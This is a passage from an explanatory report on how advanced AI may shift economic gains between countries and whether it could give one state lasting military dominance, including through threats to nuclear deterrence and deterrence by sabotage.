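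The split between countries is more reliable than the total, because changing the number of conversations worldwide changes every country's gain in the same proportion. But the split assumes that people use ChatGPT and other systems for the same work as Claude. If students and shopkeepers in poorer countries mostly use other chatbots, the 96% figure is too high. The split also leaves out China, the largest middle-income economy.

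Within countries, the gains go mostly to well-paid occupations. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is 0 when each occupation gains in proportion to its share of employment, and close to 1 when nearly all the gains go to the best-paid jobs. The United States scores 0.49, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. Even in the United States, professionals make up 23% of workers but account for 84% of the time saved. A poor country can therefore have a small group of lawyers and programmers who gain as much as their counterparts abroad, while most of its workers gain almost nothing.

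This concentration has begun to fall in many countries. Between November 2025 and February 2026 the index declined in 53 of 110 countries, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months. Some of the change may be because a wider range of customers now use Claude, rather than because AI has spread to more occupations. Declines were more common in countries where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen attribute this to the models' training data, which covers those countries' laws and institutions better.

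### Official forecasts of growth

International organisations mostly expect AI to widen the income gap between countries, for reasons that don't depend on AGI. The IMF's managing director estimated in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (Georgieva, 2024) that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. "Affect" can mean helping a worker or replacing one. On these figures, poor countries face less disruption but also have fewer jobs that AI could make more productive.

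*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) models the world economy using this kind of exposure, along with each country's preparedness and access to data and technology. In the model, AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access reduced the gap but were unlikely to close it, because a country where most people farm by hand gains less from AI that does office work such as drafting contracts.

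*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, also concludes that rich countries gain more from generative AI in the short term. Industries that depend on knowledge and skilled labour benefit the most, and rich countries have more of them.

The IMF result is less dramatic than it may sound. Suppose AI raises output over a decade by 4% in a rich country and 2% in a poor one, and the rich country starts with 20 times the income per person. The ratio rises to

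20 × 1.04 / 1.02 ≈ 20.4.

That is far below the 100-fold divergence in many of RAND's simulations, largely because the models make different assumptions. The IMF model by Cerutti and colleagues links growth to the adoption of AI, whereas RAND's extreme cases usually require AI to speed up the leader's own research. Economists disagree even about AI's ordinary effect on productivity. In a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Cerutti and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu's low estimate for the United States with a more optimistic one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

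In *The Next Great Divergence*, its December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to the region's annual growth and raise productivity by up to 5% in fields such as health and finance. It also warns that AI could reverse decades in which poorer countries narrowed the gap with richer ones, because countries start with such different infrastructure, skills and institutions. The growth figure is a potential gain for countries that adopt AI well, not a forecast for each country. It isn't directly comparable with the IMF's figures for income groups, which come from a different model. The UNDP and the IMF agree that a country can gain in absolute terms while falling further behind others.

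### Profits and taxes

AI can be used in one country, earn profits in a second and produce tax revenue in a third. Suppose an accounting firm in Madrid pays an American supplier €20 for an AI service that saves it €100 of staff time. The firm is €80 better off and may pass some of that on to its staff or customers. The supplier pays part of the €20 to chipmakers and the owners of data centres, perhaps in other countries. If the supplier had no competitors and raised its price to €95, the Spanish firm would gain only €5, but Microsoft's adoption figure for Spain would stay the same.

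Fan and Nguyen count the whole €100 in Spain because they value the saving where the user works. Their estimate does not show how the supplier and the customer divide the saving, or how the firm divides its share between owners and employees. Sales are far more concentrated than users are. Even China's leading AI companies earn only a fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and most other countries have no comparable company.

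Spain can tax the accounting firm's extra profit and charge value-added tax when a consumer buys a subscription. Tax on the AI supplier's profit goes mainly to the countries where the supplier reports that profit. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed in outline to tax part of the largest multinationals' profits where their customers are, but the treaty has not taken effect. Where the supplier's profit is taxed matters more as AI improves, because Spain taxes a Spanish worker's wages, but if a foreign AI service replaces the worker, part of that tax base may leave the country with the fee.

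### Proposals for sharing the gains

The easiest way to help other countries is to make AI cheap or free for people who can't afford it. OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of its lowest-priced paid plan in November 2025, and Estonia has given secondary-school students free accounts through a national programme. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* favours "small AI", meaning affordable systems that developers adapt to a particular task and language. A model that helps nurses in Malawi use a treatment guide could be worth more there than a subscription to a frontier model.

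Free access does little for someone without electricity or the internet, though, and it may mainly help educated city-dwellers who would have paid anyway. Companies can also use it to win customers. A school system that reorganises its teaching around a free service has little bargaining power when the free period ends. Small models that a government can run itself avoid much of that problem, but they won't match a frontier system in work where the competitor with the best AI wins.

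Shared compute would let researchers and businesses run or train their own models. India's government rents tens of thousands of AI chips to domestic users at a subsidised price. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to build computing power, skills and data in developing countries. That would help universities and ministries, but it would be tiny for a whole economy. At the price British testers measured for GLM-5.2, the whole fund would pay for the model to attempt the work of about 650,000 full-time employees for a year.

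The expense would also recur, because chips wear out and newer ones soon outperform them. A shared centre needs a permanent budget, cheap power and export permission from the country that controls the chips. Subsidised compute therefore seems better suited to adapting models for local needs than to building models to rival the leading ones.

Profit-sharing tries to deal with the possibility that one company earns an enormous amount. Under the *Windfall Clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. That threshold is now about $1.2 trillion a year. If a company earned $2 trillion and had pledged 20% of the excess, it would owe

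20% × ($2 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $160 billion,

or about $20 for every person in the world. The promise costs a company almost nothing today, which makes it easier to sign. It might also be worth almost nothing later, because a company that rich could fight the pledge in court, move its profits elsewhere or persuade its government to cancel the obligation.

OpenAI's history is a partial test of pledges to share the gains from AI. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The non-profit may still receive a lot of money, and could receive it sooner than under the cap. But OpenAI removed the cap before it had ever applied, and nothing required the non-profit to divide its income fairly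 between countries. A pledge to share gains between countries would need an outside body with the legal power to enforce it.

In a joint project, countries would own the AI together instead of waiting for a donation. Supporters often compare the idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. AI has had smaller collaborations, such as the one behind BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022. More than 1,000 researchers helped create it, using a French public supercomputer to train it. BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced two years earlier. It showed that an international group could build a large model and give it away, but not that such a group could keep pace with the most advanced AI developers.

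CERN's discoveries rarely give one member an immediate commercial or military advantage over another, but AGI could give both. The country closest to building it would have the most to contribute and the least reason to share. A coalition without that country could still pool its money and engineers, and no foreign company could switch off the model it built. But its members would have to agree on who could use the chips, where to put them and how to keep the work secret, while the leading companies kept working without having to negotiate.

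## Whether one state could gain lasting military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the first country with superintelligence could dominate every other country militarily, even those with nuclear weapons. Several political scientists disagree. They argue that rivals would adapt, that armed forces would need years to absorb the technology, and that no leader could trust an untested plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the other 184 members of the United Nations could be much more vulnerable.

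### A century of weapons in a decade

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would be like having billions of scientists and engineers who never stop working. He imagines them making a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of that size can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

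If AI were improving very quickly, he thinks even a few months' lead could be decisive, because superhuman hacking might cripple a rival's forces before any new weapons were ready. With a longer lead, robot factories could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological gap can decide a conventional battle once the better weapons exist in quantity, but much weaker evidence that a country could open such a gap in two or three years. The United States had spent many years buying its weapons and training people to use them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A country with a century's worth of new designs would still have to build and test the weapons and train people to use them. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for another 12 years after his defeat.

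### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on which countries can afford it and reorganise their forces to use it. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*. The equipment costs less if civilian companies already make something similar. Reorganising is easier for forces that spend heavily on experiments, define their purpose broadly and have few old interests to protect.

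Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and deep reorganisation. Britain's navy built the first ones during the First World War but treated them mainly as support for battleships. By the early 1940s the American and Japanese navies had reorganised around air power and were well ahead. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required less reorganisation. On Horowitz's theory, rich rivals can copy an innovation that mainly costs money, but one that requires deep reorganisation gives its first successful user a longer advantage. As in Ding's history of economic adoption, that user may not be the inventor.

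An army can rent or download an AI model cheaply, so simple uses should spread quickly. Rebuilding a whole force around autonomous weapons would be much harder. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, says in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it. In his view, a military that can't do so can't benefit from the AI available to it.

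*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) found similar worries among 111 American practitioners and experts, most of them current or former officials. Respondents thought that staff who didn't understand AI, poorly organised data and slow purchasing limited its military use more than the technology did. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Yet 63% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032. If they are right about both, AGI may well arrive before American forces are ready for it. The survey recruited people through professional networks, so it may overrepresent those who already consider AI important.

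AGI could do some of the reorganising itself, such as planning supplies, writing training courses and finding waste in a budget. But commanders would still have to agree on which units to disband and whose budget to cut. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Turning a design for a drone swarm into a working force takes thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests.

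### Drones, hacking and military AI today

The war in Ukraine shows how fast a cheap innovation can spread between two determined enemies. Both armies fly small drones built largely from commercial parts. Weisiger (2025) notes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that as these drones became more important, both sides began jamming their radio links and putting up nets. Drone makers responded with drones steered through fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't block. Russian units used these widely in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed within about a year.

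This fits Horowitz's theory, because the drones are cheap and rely on civilian technology. But neither army has had a lead of anywhere near 20 years, so the war provides little evidence about what such a lead would do. Weisiger infers that an army with AGI would keep losing equipment and need constant replacements. Aschenbrenner's argument could still hold, since a country with robot factories might replace its drones far faster than its enemy could.

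Hacking ability spreads quickly too. In the British government's tests, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In real wars, though, hacking has done less damage than many people feared. Weisiger points out that Russia has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine but has never disabled the country with them. Human hackers may be a poor guide to what AGI could do, but even AGI would struggle to reach a computer that isn't connected to any network.

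The United States and China are both bringing AI into their armed forces. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees AI tools, according to Foreign Affairs. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a February 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, on China's use of AI to help run warships, assess threats, and operate unmanned systems for surveillance and attack. These reports show that both countries have access to military AI, but they are poor evidence of which country uses it better, because giving employees accounts or installing systems on ships may change very little about how people fight.

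### From victory to control

Superior intelligence has limited value against an enemy who deliberately acts unpredictably. If a general picks one of three routes by rolling a die, even a superintelligence can guess the right one only a third of the time, though it could still react faster once the attack began. Weisiger uses Germany's defeat of France in 1940 to show how risky a brilliant plan can be. If French and British commanders had spotted the main attack sooner, they might have surrounded the German army. Even if AGI found the best plan available, that plan could still fail.

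Fearon expects AGI to help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers must cross open ground while better sensors and weapons search for them. But he allows for exceptions. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AGI could therefore help a country seize disputed territory without giving it general military dominance.

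Winning a war is also much easier than governing the defeated country. American forces took about three weeks to reach Baghdad in 2003 and then spent years fighting insurgents. Weisiger argues that the United States had plenty of military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but couldn't use it to make people accept the government it wanted for them. He doubts that AI-written propaganda would have worked, since people who suspected its source might resist harder.

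Aschenbrenner's best reply is his worry that a dictator could use AI-controlled robot police and mass surveillance to detect and crush all opposition. Occupying armies usually have too few soldiers and informers, and machines could fill both roles. If robots become that capable, Iraq and Afghanistan will be much weaker precedents. But AGI could arrive long before such robots do.

### Destroying every nuclear weapon at once

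Nuclear deterrence is the hardest test for any claim of military dominance. A country has a *second-strike capability* if it could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The security analyst Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that attacking such a country first would be suicidal.

Fearon explains why nuclear weapons make economic size less important. Before they existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. North Korea is small and poor, but its missiles and its artillery within range of Seoul make an invasion far too dangerous. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, ten times the ratio in RAND's extreme simulations, yet the United States still can't force North Korea to disarm. Fearon compares a war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which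 the stronger side usually won. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack and stop any that survived. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country with much better AI might do so. The table lists these methods and countermeasures that Pimpale and Fearon discuss.

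| Target | How AI could help the attacker | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Radar and laser satellites to find them, underwater drones to follow them | Use decoys or patrol in protected waters |
| Mobile launchers | Frequent radar images from orbit | Disperse launchers and add decoys |
| Silos | More accurate missiles | Build more silos or launch on warning |
| Command systems | Discovery of software flaws | Isolate computers and keep codes on paper |
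| Surviving missiles | Cheaper interceptors, including some in orbit | Add missiles and decoys, or deliver bombs by sea or by smuggling |

Submarines are the most difficult targets. Under some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake that radar satellites can detect. Pimpale says lasers could find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. One suggestion in Fearon's collection is that countries could hide submarines in large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where an enemy's underwater drones could not reach them. But Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, so a laser satellite might find a submarine there more easily than in the Pacific.

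The attacker would need an extraordinarily high success rate. Suppose it had to destroy 100 launchers and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Even if an attack had a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, at least one would survive about 10% of the time. Missile defence could intercept the missiles from a few surviving launchers. But failures might not be independent, because one fault in the satellite network could save dozens of launchers at once. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole attack. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty, and to consider whether the president would believe it.

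Pimpale's case depends largely on cost. He thinks AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, without any progress in robotics. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the country building missiles has the advantage. If interceptors cost $100,000, the advantage would shift to the country building them. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold one he forecasts would make each interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile.

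His own data make even a tenfold reduction look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, production takes 31% to 51% of spending, and research, development and administration take the rest. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, production would also have to become roughly 70% to 80% cheaper, even though it includes materials and physical work. Interceptors in orbit are at a further disadvantage because they circle the Earth, so only a small fraction are within reach of a launch site at any moment.

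The attacker would also have to stay ahead in AI while it built all this. Satellite networks and missile defences take years to build, much longer than today's leads in AI last, and rivals would see the satellites being launched. A disarming strike therefore probably requires a lasting industrial lead as well as a lead in AI.

Defenders can also be slow. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), Pruet and colleagues note that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began construction in 2020 and won't be finished until 2031. They imagine that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have advanced as much as it would in a century at today's pace, and the last of the 12 planned submarines would not yet have gone on patrol. Decoys and new missiles take less time to build, but a country that noticed the threat late might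 still be vulnerable for a few years.

Experts disagree sharply about whether advanced AI could let a country destroy a rival's deterrent, and most give no numerical probabilities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably do it, and Pimpale calls it a realistic possibility for a country with a large AI lead. Fearon considers it unlikely against a country that has prepared well. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too complex for any computer. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting such an attack. Sam Winter-Levy, who appeared with Lalwani on 80,000 Hours, notes that AI experts and nuclear experts each tend to understand only their own half of the problem. Fearon's position seems stronger for the next decade because Pimpale's plan requires several enormous projects to succeed together.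 Fearon's would be weaker if robots made those projects cheap.

Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that a rival can find hidden weapons might undermine deterrence. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a frightened government might build more weapons or adopt *launch on warning*, a policy of firing its missiles before incoming ones land. A false alarm could then start a war. Horowitz (2026) expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. Respondents in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues feared an accident more than any other nuclear outcome.

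### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from its first atomic test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. During that time, the Soviet government rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, kept its armies in Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The monopoly may have discouraged an invasion of Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin ever intended one.

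The bomb gave the United States less military advantage in practice than it seemed to. The country had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by themselves force a surrender. American intelligence also overestimated how long the lead would last. Three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

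The comparison with AGI is imperfect, partly because a trained model is easy to copy. A country with enough chips could run millions of copies at once, whereas the United States had to make each bomb separately. AGI would also be easier to use in a limited way. Stalin could reasonably doubt that the United States would destroy Moscow to reopen a road to Berlin, but he would have had more reason to fear an attack that only shut down his radar. AI may also speed up its own improvement, which atomic bombs couldn't do. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, a country with a four-year monopoly would make as much progress as it ordinarily would in 40 years.

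In another respect, dominance would be harder to achieve than the comparison suggests. China and Russia already have nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none during the American monopoly. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam. A state that restored a nuclear monopoly might therefore still not win everyday disputes.

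### Why sudden gains could provoke an attack

Pruet and colleagues distinguish between gradual and sudden gains in AI from extra compute. Gradual gains give a country that is behind time to adjust. But if a little more compute can bring a sudden leap, the leader may gain a decisive advantage before anyone can respond, which gives the weaker country a reason to attack the leader's AI projects first.

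Suppose *p* is the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, and *L* is what the weaker country would then lose. An attack prevents this with probability *s* and costs *C*, including any retaliation. Attacking makes sense if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *s* is 50%. If gains are gradual and *p* is 5%, an attack avoids an expected loss of 2.5, which is less than *C*, so the weaker country has no reason to strike. If sudden gains raise *p* to 60%, an attack avoids an expected loss of 30, and the weaker country has a reason to strike. But if secure nuclear weapons would reduce *L* to 30, the attack would avoid an expected loss of 9, which is again less than *C*. Countries that trust their nuclear forces therefore have less reason to attack a rival's data centres.

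OpenAI's version assumes that the weaker country always stays behind. A country that expects to catch up in seven months has more reason to wait, while one that expects AI research to speed up and the gap to grow has more reason to act early. The measured delays between today's models favour waiting, but they could change quickly if advances in AI began to speed up AI research itself.

Today's AI looks most like an intermediate case that Pruet and colleagues call "spiky", in which AI has extraordinary ability in narrow fields such as cybersecurity. The leading state might gain new military options suddenly even if its AI improved smoothly. For example, a planner that looks five moves ahead would always fall into a military trap that is visible only six moves ahead, but looking one move further would be enough to avoid it.

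Governments' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety to stay ahead. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which has been declining as companies keep their best models and methods secret.

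### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang say they think these incentives could produce a kind of stability, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. Each state holds back from a bid for superintelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could use spies and cyberattacks first, and bomb data centres if those failed. The paper's strategy also includes keeping AI chips away from terrorists and criminals, and making more chips at home.

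The name refers to *mutual assured destruction*, the threat of retaliation that has helped prevent nuclear war. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before a rival had done any harm and would depend on a guess about its next model. Pruet and colleagues point out that research inside a small data centre may be almost impossible to see from outside. A state could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

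Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and was still enriching uranium when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. An AI company could restore a damaged training run from a backup much faster than Iran could rebuild a centrifuge hall. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a rival with a large lead will already have trained very capable AI.

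Attacks on a nuclear power's data centres could easily start a war. Secret attacks are also hard to deter, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify, as Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes. Fearon's argument challenges the whole plan, because if AGI can't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, a nuclear-armed country that falls behind has much less to fear and so less reason to risk war. Supporters can reply that frightened governments will sabotage each other anyway, so clear warnings and agreed limits would be safer than improvisation. That is a reasonable argument for talking to rivals, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage to keep the peace.

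Mueller suggests that states could also protect their AI projects well enough to make attacks pointless, or reassure rivals by sharing information and technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise, for example by running it on distinctive hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their access to markets. Verification would be the difficult part, because the same general model could plan both hospital deliveries and missile attacks.
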